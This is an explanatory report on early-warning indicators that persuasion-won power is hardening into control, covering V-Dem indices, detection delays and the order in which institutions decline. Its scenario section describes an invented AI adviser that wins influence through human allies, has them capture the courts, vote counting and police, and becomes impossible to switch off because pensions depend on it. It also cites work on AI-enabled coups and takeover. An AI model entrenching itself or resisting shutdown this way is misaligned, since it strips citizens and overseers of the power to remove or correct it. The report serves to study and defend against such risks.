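# Early-warning indicators that power won by persuasion is hardening into control

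## What hardening means and how much warning is needed

Elected governments sometimes become impossible to remove. For example, a president might win a fair election, fill the courts with supporters, change who counts the votes, and a few years later stay in office despite losing public support. Political scientists call a substantial decline in the institutions that hold a government accountable *autocratization*, or democratic backsliding if the country began as a democracy. Early-warning indicators are events and measurements that tend to come before a government becomes impossible to remove, such as the dismissal of senior judges or a falling score for press freedom.

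Advances in artificial intelligence have widened the problem, because a persuasive AI system, or people acting on its behalf, could gain influence over a state by convincing voters, officials and followers. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has entrenched itself in a state, so the institutional signals all come from human governments, and some of them may apply poorly to AI.

### The removal test

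Persuasion-won power is influence over decisions that comes from convincing people, and it ends if they withdraw their support. A popular party leader has this kind of power, and so does a chatbot that a minister consults every morning. Control is power that persists without consent because its holder commands force, courts, vote counting or systems that others cannot do without. Hardening is the change from persuasion-won power to control, and it is complete when withdrawing support can no longer remove the holder.

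Which kind of power a holder has depends on whether the people who were persuaded could remove the holder by lawful and practical means if they changed their minds tomorrow. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) wanted to replace the ancient question of who should rule with an almost technical one about how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he had sorted all states into those that allow this and those that do not.

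In this test, "lawful" means that a legal route exists, such as an election, a no-confidence vote or the cancellation of a contract. "Practical" means that the route works when people use it. For example, a ministry may have the legal right to switch off an AI system that pays the country's pensions, but no other way to pay them. "Tomorrow" refers to when people change their minds, and the holder of power may leave later. A president whom voters can dismiss at an election two years away still passes the test, provided that the election will happen and the count will be honest.

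A president who packs a court takes a step towards control even if most voters approve, because what matters is what those voters could do if they later withdrew their support. Popper noted that the Athenians knew a popular vote could give a leader the powers of a tyrant, and he held that no majority, however large, should be entitled to give up the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government.

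No one tries to remove a holder of power while it is popular, and by the time someone does, the answer may come too late to be useful. Observers therefore can't run the test itself. They have to inspect the mechanisms that supporters would need to remove the holder and judge whether those still work. The test also assumes that supporters change their minds. A holder that filters what its supporters read could remain formally removable for years while hardly anyone comes across a reason to remove it.

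### How far persuasion reaches

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models shifted people's political opinions more than championship debaters or professional canvassers did. But the average shift shrank from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause.

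Both teams paid people to take part, and a campaign that has to attract its own audience would probably achieve less. The fading of the effect is more relevant to hardening. The follow-up measured what remained of a short exchange, whereas an adviser in daily use could keep renewing its influence. But if the effect does lapse without renewal, a holder of power that relies on persuasion alone has to keep persuading, which gives it a reason to look for something more durable.

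### From adviser to fixture: a scenario

In an invented republic with an elected president, a parliament and a constitutional court, ministries license an AI adviser in year one for analysis and drafting, and millions of citizens use the same product at home. This much is close to current practice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI inside the Pentagon's network.

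The republic's adviser gains its influence by being good at its job. The same essay imagines a politician who ignores an AI system's warning about a bill, suffers badly for it, and learns to listen. Later the AI makes a false claim about a trusted colleague in the same helpful tone as its many true ones, and the reports that seem to confirm it all trace back to the same AI. Outsiders can see the contracts and the user numbers but not the conversations.

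During year two, some of the adviser's users become followers. They organise, raise money and put up candidates, and the adviser writes the speeches. These followers are its human allies, meaning people who act for an AI system because it has persuaded, paid or recruited them, whether or not they know its aims. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on AI and political power, argues that an AI system could back many such allies and concentrate on those who make progress. The essay reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice attacks and push back, and replies that Lenin and Bonaparte took over states all the same. Those examples show that a takeover can happen but not how likely it is, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. In the republic, the new party, its donors and its candidates' lavish praise of the adviser are all public.

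In November of year three, the allies win the presidency and a majority in parliament in a fair election. The result of the removal test is still reassuring, because voters who turned against the adviser could elect a president who would cancel its contract.

In January of year four, parliament enlarges the constitutional court from nine seats to fifteen, and the president fills the six new seats with allies. In spring, the president replaces the leadership of the electoral management body, the authority that registers voters, runs elections and declares results. The new chair hands the voter register and the tabulation of votes to the adviser. In autumn, the police are purged. (A purge is the removal of officers or officials outside normal rotation, to replace them with loyal people or to weaken their institution.) Meanwhile, the adviser takes over payroll and benefits, and the ministries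 lay off the staff who knew the old systems. Each step leaves a public trace, such as a statute, a notice of appointment or a list of redundancies.

By July of year five, a scandal has turned most of the country against the adviser. The opposition collects enough signatures for a referendum on switching it off. The electoral management body rejects the signatures, the court upholds the rejection, and the police clear the square outside parliament. One minister, a former ally, orders a shutdown anyway. Pension payments stop within two days, and the minister withdraws the order. Hardening is complete because the people the adviser persuaded have changed their minds and still cannot remove it.

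The ways to challenge those in power closed one at a time and in public, so no single appointment hardened their power into control. After the court changed hands, the electoral authority was still independent. After the electoral authority lost its independence, an honest police force might still have refused to clear the square.

The public record does not show who is directing the process. It is AI-directed if an AI system steers it towards the system's own ends, but not if people carry it out using AI as a tool. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, a company head's ally wins the US presidency, and loyalists then gradually replace the president's advisers. According to its closing notes, a takeover by a chief executive with obedient AI would look much the same from outside as one by an AI system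 that exploits the executive and later turns on him. Evidence of AI direction therefore has to come from something other than the appointments, though it isn't needed to judge whether removal is still possible.

### Three kinds of accountability

The routes that closed in the republic fit a scheme that political scientists already use. In *Constraining Governments*, Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020) define accountability as the constraints that limit a government's use of power in practice, because others can demand that it justify its actions and can punish it. They sort these constraints by who applies them. Voters exercise vertical accountability through elections and political parties. Other state bodies, including the legislature, the courts and oversight agencies such as an ombudsman, exercise horizontal accountability. The media and civil society exercise diagonal accountability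 by uncovering information, publicising it and organising protest.

The three kinds of accountability differ in what they can do. As Lührmann and her co-authors point out, journalists can expose misconduct but cannot penalize it, and diagonal accountability succeeds only if another institution acts on what they find. An active press is therefore weak evidence that a government can still be removed. Elections are mainly a means of enforcement, and they depend on someone else to tell voters what there is to punish. In the republic, the court packing damaged horizontal accountability and the capture of the electoral authority damaged vertical accountability. The adviser's influence over what people read had been weakening diagonal accountability since year one, without any single event that marked the decline.

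The three kinds of accountability can change years apart, so observers have good reason to track them separately. In South Africa's transition from apartheid, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, diagonal accountability in 1990 after the release of political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections. These were improvements, and a decline need not happen in the reverse order.

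The scheme needs one adjustment for AI. It describes checks on the executive branch, but an AI adviser holds no office, so voters cannot remove it and parliament cannot impeach it. All three kinds of accountability reach it through its human allies, who have the authority to switch it off. The condition of the ordinary checks on politicians therefore still matters, even if an AI system influences those politicians.

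### Usable lead time

In the scenario the court packing came 18 months before hardening. That sounds like ample warning, but most of it can disappear before anyone acts. Usable lead time is what remains:

usable lead time = H − (R + V + D + E)

Here H is the time from the warning event to hardening, R is the time until a report of the event reaches the people who could respond, V is the time they need to verify it, D is the time they need to decide, and E is the time before their response takes effect. If the result is negative, even an accurate warning comes too late to be useful.

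Suppose the responders rely on an annual index. The best known come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). Its Electoral Democracy Index rates the quality of elections and related freedoms from 0 to 1, and its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and the rule of law. V-Dem's scores describe each country as of 31 December, and its *Democracy Reports* come out in March. Court packing in January of year four would therefore not appear until March of year five, 14 months later, leaving four months to verify, decide and act. A weekly log of political events would record it within days, leaving more than 17 months. The table assumes, for illustration, that verification takes one month, a decision two, and an effective response three.

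| Months | Annual index | Weekly event log |
|---|---|---|
| Court packing to hardening (H) | 18 | 18 |
| Court packing to report (R) | 14 | under 0.25 |
| Left to verify, decide and act | 4 | over 17 |
| Verify, decide, take effect (V + D + E) | 6 | 6 |
| Usable lead time | −2 | over 11 |

January is the worst month for an annual index. The same packing in December would reach readers in about three months. The table also makes the index look a little worse than it should, because some of the delay is time spent checking. V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator independently, while an entry in a weekly log may rest on a single news story. Even with three months for verification instead of one, the log would leave more than nine months.

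Nuclear inspectors work backwards from the time available. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the International Atomic Energy Agency bases its target time for detecting a diversion of nuclear material on roughly how long a state would need to turn that material into weapon components. In the republic's case, subtracting the six months needed for a response from the 18 available leaves 12, so any source slower than that cannot help with this event. The remedies are a faster source or quicker decisions. A tripwire, a single event agreed in advance to trigger a set response, is meant to make decisions quicker. With a tripwire on court packing, most of the two months for deciding would fall before the event.

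Reacting to earlier events, such as the first praise of the adviser from a party platform, would gain time but produce more false alarms. False alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (Dotson and Peters, 1990) shows the same tradeoff in flood forecasting. It used 29 years of records from a small river basin in Nebraska to test what would have happened if a set flow at an upstream gauge had triggered a flood alarm. With the trigger at 200 cubic feet per second, the alarm would have sounded 45 times for 16 floods, so 36% of alarms would have been genuine, and 69% of the floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice. With a trigger of about 350, 70% of alarms would have been genuine, but only 53% of floods would have come with that much notice.

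How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the predicted event happens when nothing else is known. The base rate of breakdown is high for democracies already in decline. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites 2021 research that found only a fifth of democracies avert breakdown once autocratization has begun. It also cites a count of 42 countries undergoing autocratization in 2023, from the Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT) dataset, which uses fixed rules to identify periods of sustained change in the Electoral Democracy Index. These figures favour early alarms, but they cover only countries already in decline. One controversial appointment in an otherwise stable country is much weaker evidence of coming breakdown.

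H is the one term in the formula that nobody can look up, because observers learn it only after a case has ended. Every completed case is a human one, and human rulers need time to harden their power because they need people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, stresses that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Finding loyal replacements for disloyal ones is slow and conspicuous. Forethought expects that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could fill those posts, and it singles out electoral commissions as a place where this would be especially dangerous. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that a government that needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it. Hardening could then go faster than in any human case, and some warning events, such as the purge of a government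 department, might never occur because software would already be doing the work.

Not everything would necessarily speed up. Elections and judicial terms follow the calendar however fast anyone thinks, and if an AI system still needs people to run power stations and data centres, those people can refuse to cooperate. Nobody has data that would settle how the pressures for and against speed balance, but the formula can show the effect of guessing wrong. If hardening took nine months instead of 18 and a response still took six, the annual index would report the court packing five months after the last chance to reverse it, and the weekly log would leave less than three months to spare.

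## Reading the V-Dem indices and allowing for their delay

The court packing in the invented republic took 14 months to reach readers of an annual index, counting only the wait for publication. A second, usually longer delay comes from how V-Dem turns expert opinion into numbers and from the rules researchers use to decide that a country is in decline. People who rely on the published list of declining countries learn of most declines two or more years after they began. The underlying scores change sooner but produce more false alarms.

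### From expert ratings to a score

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, rather than how democratic a country is overall. The experts answer on scales with a written definition for each step. The scale for whether an election was free and fair runs from 0, where the official results had almost nothing to do with what voters wanted, to 4, where any errors were largely unintentional and made no real difference. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), 77% of the experts hold a doctorate, and 61% come from or live in the country they mainly rate.

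Five or more experts typically rate each indicator, and they often disagree. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) reports that the standard deviation among experts answering the same question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly a full point on a scale from 0 to 4.

V-Dem reconciles its experts' ratings using a statistical model, which Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. The model estimates something that can't be observed directly, such as the real level of censorship, together with each expert's strictness and reliability. Strictness is how bad things have to get before an expert moves from a 3 to a 2. Experts whose ratings rise when everyone else's fall are treated as less reliable and count for less. Suppose five experts all rate a country 3, and then three lower their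 rating to 2, a fourth stays at 3, and a fifth goes up to 4. The plain average drops by 0.4. The model's estimate would probably drop further, because it would give the fifth expert less weight and allow for the possibility that the fourth is lenient.

Each estimate comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the model is right. The interval widens as the experts disagree more, and V-Dem carries this uncertainty through to the indices. The intervals do not cover errors that all the experts share. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if everyone rating a country became stricter in the same years, the model probably could not adjust, and the country would appear to have declined.

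V-Dem combines the indicators into components, and the components into the two indices. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components. Two of them, the share of citizens who may vote and whether officials hold office through elections, are largely matters of fact. The other three, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, each draw on six to nine expert-rated indicators. V-Dem combines the five components once by addition and once by multiplication, then averages the results. The Liberal Democracy Index adds three more components: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and a combined measure of individual liberties and equality before the law.

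A hypothetical example shows how much combining the components can hide. A country scores 0.9 on all five electoral components until its government silences enough of the press to cut freedom of expression to 0.7. If the components have equal weight, their weighted sum falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and their product from 0.59 to 0.46. The index, halfway between the two, falls from 0.75 to 0.66, a drop of about 0.09, although freedom of expression fell by 0.2.

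### When a decline counts as an episode

That 0.09 would not put the country on the list of autocratizers. Under the ERT rules, a potential episode starts in a year when the Electoral Democracy Index changes by more than 0.01. It counts as an episode if such changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years, and as fluctuation otherwise. A country that loses 0.05 a year crosses the threshold in its third year, and one that loses 0.02 a year crosses it in its sixth.

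The threshold is high because the scores are imprecise. For the United States in 2025, V-Dem put the Electoral Democracy Index at 0.74, with a 68% interval from 0.69 to 0.79, which is as wide as the threshold itself. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.04, noise alone would regularly lead to accusations against governments. A wrong accusation harms a research institute much more than a late one, but people who need a warning would weigh those harms differently.

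Once a country crosses the threshold, the rules back-date the start of its episode to when the decline began, and the counts for past years rise. This is sensible for historians, but it can mislead anyone testing how well the data would have predicted a breakdown. The finished dataset might show that an episode began six years before a democracy collapsed, although nobody reading the reports at the time could have known it for the first four of those years. A fair test has to use the versions of the data that were available at the time.

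In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the starting and ending points of episodes arbitrary in many respects and prefer to compare all countries over the same span of years.

### The United States in 2025

The United States is an example of the indices responding about as fast as they can. Its Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (68% interval 0.51 to 0.62). The drop was about three times larger than any other country's that year, and V-Dem counts only 36 larger ones among 25,464 yearly observations since 1789. Disagreement among the experts can't explain a drop this large, because even doubling the interval, to cover roughly 95% of the probability, would raise its upper end only to about 0.67, well below the 2024 estimate.

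Legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues point to Congress letting the president cancel or redirect spending it had approved, and often failing to scrutinise his appointments. Judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

The election scores did not change, partly because V-Dem's experts rate election-specific indicators only in election years. The 2025 figures therefore describe the 2024 vote, which the experts judged free and fair. These indicators weigh heavily in the Electoral Democracy Index, which also excludes legislative constraints, so the index fell by only 0.10. As a result, one of the steepest declines on record was a borderline case under the ERT rules, and a smaller fall in 2024 helped it reach the threshold.

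In March 2025, the latest Liberal Democracy Index showed a fall from 0.79 to 0.75 for the United States, which still counted as a liberal democracy. President Trump had already pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on 20 January, the first day of his second term. V-Dem published the scores for the first year of that term on 17 March 2026, almost 14 months after the pardons.

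The rule about election years matters most for the removal test because it delays the scores for elections, which voters would use to remove the government. A stable election score between elections is therefore no evidence that the next count will be honest. In the invented republic, when the captured electoral authority threw out the referendum signatures, nearly all the indicators of clean elections would still have reflected the fair election of year three, unless there had been another national vote since.

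A sharp fall in an index does not prove that a government can no longer be voted out. Mauritius had declined so far by 2023 that Nord and colleagues class it as a borderline autocracy for that year, yet its voters changed the government in the 2024 election. The next ratings of US election quality will cover the November 2026 midterms and should appear in March 2027.

### How late the list is

The 2026 report lists ten countries that the ERT rules identified as autocratizing for the first time. The detection delay for each country runs from its first year of decline to 2025, the year whose data put it on the list. The listed start year is the last year before the decline, so the first year of decline is one year later. The last column shows which countries the previous year's report had already flagged, either on its Watchlist of countries close to the threshold or as "near misses", which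 had come at least halfway to the threshold.

| Country | Listed start | First year of decline | Delay to 2025 data (years) | Flag in 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | – |
| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | – |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 2023 | 2 | Watchlist |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 | Watchlist |
| Slovenia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 | Watchlist |
| Italy | 2021 | 2022 | 3 | Near miss |
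| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2021 | 4 | – |
| Togo | 2016 | 2017 | 8 | Watchlist |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 2016 | 9 | – |
| Croatia | 2012 | 2013 | 12 | Near miss |

The delays run from 1 to 12 years, with a median of 2.5. Publication adds two and a half months. If the invented republic had matched the quickest cases, Kuwait and the United States, it would have appeared on the list for its January year-four court packing in March of year six, eight months after hardening was complete.

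Kuwait's Emir dissolved the National Assembly and suspended it indefinitely in 2024. Newspapers reported this at the time, but Kuwait did not join the list until March 2026.

Ten countries is a small sample, and it leaves out declines that have started but not yet crossed the threshold, some of which will turn out to have long delays. But some of the longest delays in the sample may be partly due to revised data. V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year with more experts, and the ERT rules changed slightly for the 2026 report, so Croatia may have crossed the threshold because of changes to its old scores as well as any events in 2025.

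The start years are uncertain too. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, compares two other lists of backsliding democracies built from V-Dem data. One list includes countries with a statistically significant fall from their peak liberal democracy score, and the other includes countries whose scores for vertical and horizontal accountability fell by at least 10%. The lists share 22 countries and differ on only three, which suggests that researchers can agree on which countries are backsliding. There is much less agreement on when the backsliding began. Benin's decline starts in 2018 on one list and in 2006 on the other, and India's starts in 2015 or 2014, compared with 2009 under the ERT rules. The same detection can therefore look prompt or very late, depending on the start year used.

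A lower threshold shortens some of the delays. Counting the 2025 flags as detections cuts the delay by a year for six of the ten countries and lowers the median to 1.5 years. It doesn't speed up detection of the two fastest declines, which went from no flag to the full list in a single report. A lower threshold also means watching many more countries. In the 2026 report, 24 countries had lost at least 0.05 without reaching the threshold, and eight of them had lost at least 0.075. Cyprus, Namibia and Russia were among these countries and had also been on the Watchlist the year before.

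Kaufman describes a similar bind for politicians. While illiberal leaders are still far from power, their opponents have many possible coalition partners but little clear evidence of a threat. By the time the evidence is clear, those partners have fewer reasons to join. If an index registers a threat only once the evidence is certain, its readers will see the change when a coalition is already harder to form.

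### Why single indicators move first

V-Dem publishes its indicators and indices at the same time, so watching the indicators does not shorten the wait for publication. It does avoid the other delay, the years in which a sharp fall in one institution is hidden by an average or does not register until more falls follow. The American figures show how the signal weakens at each stage.

| Measure | Before | 2025 | Fall as share of scale |
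|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the executive by bodies other than the legislature (0–4) | 3.2 (2023) | 1.4 | 45% |
| Legislature investigates the executive in practice (0–4) | 3.7 (2023) | 2.3 | 35% |
| Legislative constraints (0–1) | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | 25% |
| Freedom of expression (0–1) | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 | 21% |
| Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 | 18% |
| Electoral Democracy Index (0–1) | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 | 10% |

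The index used to decide whether a country is autocratizing moved less than a quarter as far as the indicator of executive oversight, though the scales are not strictly comparable and the starting years are one year apart.

In the United States, the fall was so large that it showed up across the indicators at once. Single indicators are more useful where a decline is slow or narrow. Nord and colleagues report that the United Kingdom's decline began in 2021 and came mostly from freedom of expression and the media. Someone following that component alone should have noticed the decline well before 2026. Worldwide, too, the fall in electoral democracy began with the freedoms of expression and organisation, while the average quality of elections stayed roughly level in countries that still held them.

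Single indicators are noisier than an index, which averages out some of the experts' errors. An observer who follows 60 indicators for a country, each with a 2% chance per year of crossing an alarm line by accident, should expect about one false alarm a year. To guard against this when they report changes in single indicators, Nord and colleagues require a fall of at least half a point, on most scales from 0 to 4, and credible intervals that do not overlap.

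An observer can reduce the problem further by choosing a few indicators in advance and counting a decline only when two related ones fall together. The natural choices for the removal test are the independence of the high court, the government's compliance with court rulings, the legislature's willingness to investigate, and the autonomy of the electoral management body, which worsened substantially in 28 countries over the past decade. Indicators of media freedom fall more often and probably earlier, but they are less directly related to whether a government can still lose office.

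If an AI system were gaining the power, the indicators would still register court packing or a captured electoral authority. But the two indices don't measure whether a ministry could function without its AI adviser, and they might mislead in one respect. V-Dem's experts rate how rigorous and impartial the public administration is. An adviser that paid every pension on time and took no bribes could raise that rating even as it became harder to remove, because the ministries were laying off the only people able to replace it.

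### The dispute over expert scores

All of this assumes that the mood of the times doesn't sway the experts' ratings. Little and Meng doubt that. They found few signs of global democratic decline in measures that require little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote has, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend over time. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were being murdered.

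Little and Meng suggest that experts may have grown harsher. News coverage of democratic backsliding has increased sharply, and experts who read it may judge the same conduct more severely than they would have ten years earlier. V-Dem's model can correct for experts who are always strict, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. They also consider the rival explanation that leaders have switched to subtler methods that only expert judgement can detect. They answer that if leaders had become better at subverting democracy, they should be winning more elections, but they are not.

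Knutsen and colleagues, replying for V-Dem, argue that the two sides are measuring different things. Among country-years that score 0.4 or more on the Electoral Democracy Index, the correlation between that index and Little and Meng's is only 0.16. They add that supposedly objective indicators also involve plenty of judgement, since somebody has to decide what counts as an opposition party or a ruling party's candidate. A shared mood would have to affect most of the experts on a country, across many narrow questions with fixed definitions, before it moved the index much. Since 2020 V-Dem has also asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, to give them a longer frame of reference. The V-Dem team tested for a recent turn towards pessimism and found no evidence of it, though they do not rule it out entirely.

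A third group reached a conclusion between these two positions. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) used observable facts to predict what the established indices should show. The predictions showed backsliding, but it began later and was milder than in some of the indices, and the average level of democracy had declined modestly at most. Two of the paper's four authors, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, had also signed the V-Dem reply, so the paper is hardly the work of V-Dem's opponents.

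The argument is mostly about world averages, and the participants agree more about individual countries than its tone implies. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) say everyone involved agrees that some countries are backsliding or breaking down. They had already named Hungary and Venezuela as cases, and they warn against using their own index to judge a single country in a single year.

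A more basic weakness of their preferred measures is that they change too late for early warning. Whether incumbents lose elections is close to the removal test itself. If a ruling party stops losing because it controls the count, the statistic will show it one or two elections later, when the warning is no longer useful. Their finding is still a useful caution against reading too much into expert scores. If incumbents kept losing at the usual rate while those scores drifted down, then most modest falls in the scores did not end with a government that nobody could remove.

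The United States is a harder case because suspicion of bias is strongest there. Little and Meng suggested that concern about the United States might affect how experts see other countries. Gorokhovskaia (2024) disputed this in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* on behalf of Freedom House, which publishes rival ratings. Little and Meng also criticised the American score in a third dataset, Polity, as implausible on its face. Polity cut the country's score from 10 to 8 after Donald Trump's election in 2016, putting it below its score for the era of legal racial segregation. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Somalia's and Haiti's.

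V-Dem's 2025 figure is open to the same objection, since it puts the United States back at its level in 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act. Nord and colleagues answer that the same total can conceal different faults, mainly exclusion from the vote and unequal civil rights in 1965, and unchecked executive power and pressure on critics in 2025. That is a fair reply, but it is also a reason to distrust comparisons of the total across sixty years. Some commentaries, including Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), took the downgrade at face value. The four principal investigators stood by the data and called the American decline the big story of the year, but they objected to what they saw as inflated language in the report and too little attention to uncertainty.

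Worldwide pessimism cannot explain the American drop, because it would have lowered scores everywhere. In 2025 the global average of the Liberal Democracy Index went from 0.374 to 0.372, and in 175 of 179 countries the change was not statistically significant. The experts who rate the United States could still have shared a reaction that the model could not remove. The best check is against facts that do not depend on their judgement, and the same report contains several. The president dismissed inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, at 17 or more agencies, and he signed 225 executive orders in a year in which Congress passed 49 laws. Such facts confirm the direction of the change, but they can't establish whether the score for legislative constraints should be 0.61 or 0.70.

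Dated events of this kind are available within days, and a reader can check each one, but they have no common scale. Democratic Erosion (2025), a research group that records such events, notes in its guide to the different measures that event data show in detail how erosion and resistance unfold but are hard to add up for comparisons between countries. An observer who wants both speed and comparability can use the events as an early warning and the expert scores, published the following March, to judge how far the damage went.

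## Judging how far the process has gone from the order and speed of decline

Researchers have found an average order in which institutions give way, so what a country has already lost may suggest how close it is to hardening into control. A weakened parliament alongside an honest electoral authority would suggest an early stage, and a captured electoral authority a late one. The order is much less useful for predicting which democracies will break down, and it does not show when a breakdown will happen. To estimate timing, observers have to look at how fast past declines went.

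### The usual order

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a common order in all 69 completed ERT episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Democracy broke down in 62 of them and survived in seven. They left out another 12 episodes that were still going on. They followed 31 V-Dem indicators of accountability: seven horizontal, 13 diagonal and 11 vertical.

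One hypothesis is that diagonal accountability, the oversight of government by the media and civil society, falls first. In the political scientist Juan Linz's classic 1978 account, an anti-democratic movement brings violence, and the government restricts civil liberties to contain it. The executive then takes powers from parliament and the courts, and elections fall last.

To test this, they used pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology that compares two indicators at a time. All 31 indicators run from 0 to 4, and in a decline they mostly move downwards. If one indicator is higher than another most of the time, the method infers that it fell later. Suppose a country passes through five stages:

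| Stage | Executive oversight | Voter registry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

The registry scores higher than oversight in four of the five stages. That is more than half, so the registry "dominates" oversight, which under this method implies that oversight fell first. Sato and colleagues pooled the stages of all the episodes and compared all 465 possible pairs of indicators in this way. An indicator's score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates. Scores can run from −30 to 30, and a high score means an early fall.

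Horizontal accountability declined first, then diagonal, then vertical, so Linz's account was right about elections but wrong about the first step. The table averages the scores that Sato and colleagues published for each indicator. The order is the same in every group of episodes they compared, but the size of the gaps varies a lot between groups.

| Episodes | Horizontal | Diagonal | Vertical |
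|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy broke down | 13.6 | 3.1 | −12.3 |
| Democracy survived | 10.0 | 4.4 | −11.5 |
| Began before 1994 | 9.6 | 7.6 | −15.1 |
| Began in 1994 or later | 15.7 | 1.5 | −11.8 |
| More democratic experience | 12.9 | 5.0 | −14.1 |
| Less democratic experience | 14.4 | 0.9 | −10.3 |

Because the method compares levels, it can mistake an institution that was always weak for one that fell early. If oversight had stood at 2 and the registry at 4 throughout, the registry would have dominated even more clearly, although neither had fallen. This probably affected the results, because the six indicators with the lowest average levels across the episodes also have the six highest scores in the breakdown cases. One of them is the harassment of journalists, which averaged 2.1 and varied less than almost any other indicator. Sato and colleagues state the assumption behind this, that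 a 2 on one indicator means the same as a 2 on another. An observer following a single country can avoid the problem by comparing each institution with its own past.

The indicators that fall last are a poor guide to how much time remains. The right to vote, multiparty elections and freedom from party bans averaged between 3.8 and 3.95 out of 4 in these democracies, nearly all of which broke down. Power can therefore be close to hardening into control while every adult can vote and several parties are on the ballot.

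### Whether the order predicts breakdown

Sato and colleagues also compared the 62 breakdowns with the seven survivals. Three indicators fell relatively early in the democracies that broke down: oversight of the executive by bodies such as auditors and prosecutors, the legislature's willingness to investigate, and the autonomy of the electoral management body. Sato and colleagues suggest that early falls in these three could be warning signs. The fairness of elections and the presence of critical media fell relatively early in the democracies that survived.

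| Indicator | Score, breakdown | Score, survival |
|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 23 | 9 |
| Legislature investigates in practice | 20 | 10 |
| Autonomy of the electoral management body | 5 | −3 |
| Critical print and broadcast media | −6 | 5 |
| Free and fair elections | −11 | 3 |

The three warning signs make sense under the removal test. A leader who has disabled the auditors and parliamentary inquiries, and who controls the body that counts the votes, has little to fear from disappointed supporters. But the statistical evidence for these signs is limited.

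There were only seven survivals: India in the early 1970s, Ecuador, South Korea, Moldova, Lesotho, France in 1965 and North Macedonia in 2000. The last two each started and ended within a single year. With so few cases, some results are odd. The biggest difference between breakdowns and survivals was in men's freedom to discuss politics, which scored −1 in the breakdowns and −18 in the survivals. Women's freedom to do so scored −3 in the survivals, and it is hard to think of a political reason for such a gap between men and women.

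Sato and colleagues' main analysis merges years in which no indicator changed. When they repeated it counting every year, women's freedom of discussion dropped to −17 in the survivals, close to the men's score. The gap for electoral autonomy shrank from eight points to three, so little of that warning sign remains. The gaps for executive oversight and legislative investigation remained larger, at 11 and 10 points.

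Anyone who predicted breakdown for all 69 episodes would have been right 90% of the time, so a warning sign has little room to improve on that guess. The breakdowns also include cases unrelated to an elected leader dismantling checks. At least seven resulted from German conquest in the two world wars, and others from military coups.

The breakdown and survival cases are very similar. The scores in the breakdown cases account for about 80% of the variation in the survival cases. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025) list this similarity among the three main findings in the abstract of their revised paper, *How Autocratization Unfolds*, which covers 63 episodes up to 2022. They call the sequence "remarkably similar" whether or not democracy survived. The three warning signs are not among the main findings.

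The earlier version gave two explanations for the similarity. The outcome might depend mostly on things outside the sequence, such as an economic crisis, or small differences in the order might have large effects. The data fit both, and the second would be very hard to establish from seven cases of survival.

Falls in executive oversight and legislative investigation are still worth watching for because they come early in most declines. They suggest that the process has started, but they are weak evidence of how it will end. Some members of the team argue in *Chains in Episodes of Democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) that existing quantitative methods cannot follow institutional change through many stages, and they propose one that can. So far they have applied it to autocracies that are opening up, where institutions may well change in a different order.

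### Whether parliament or the press goes first

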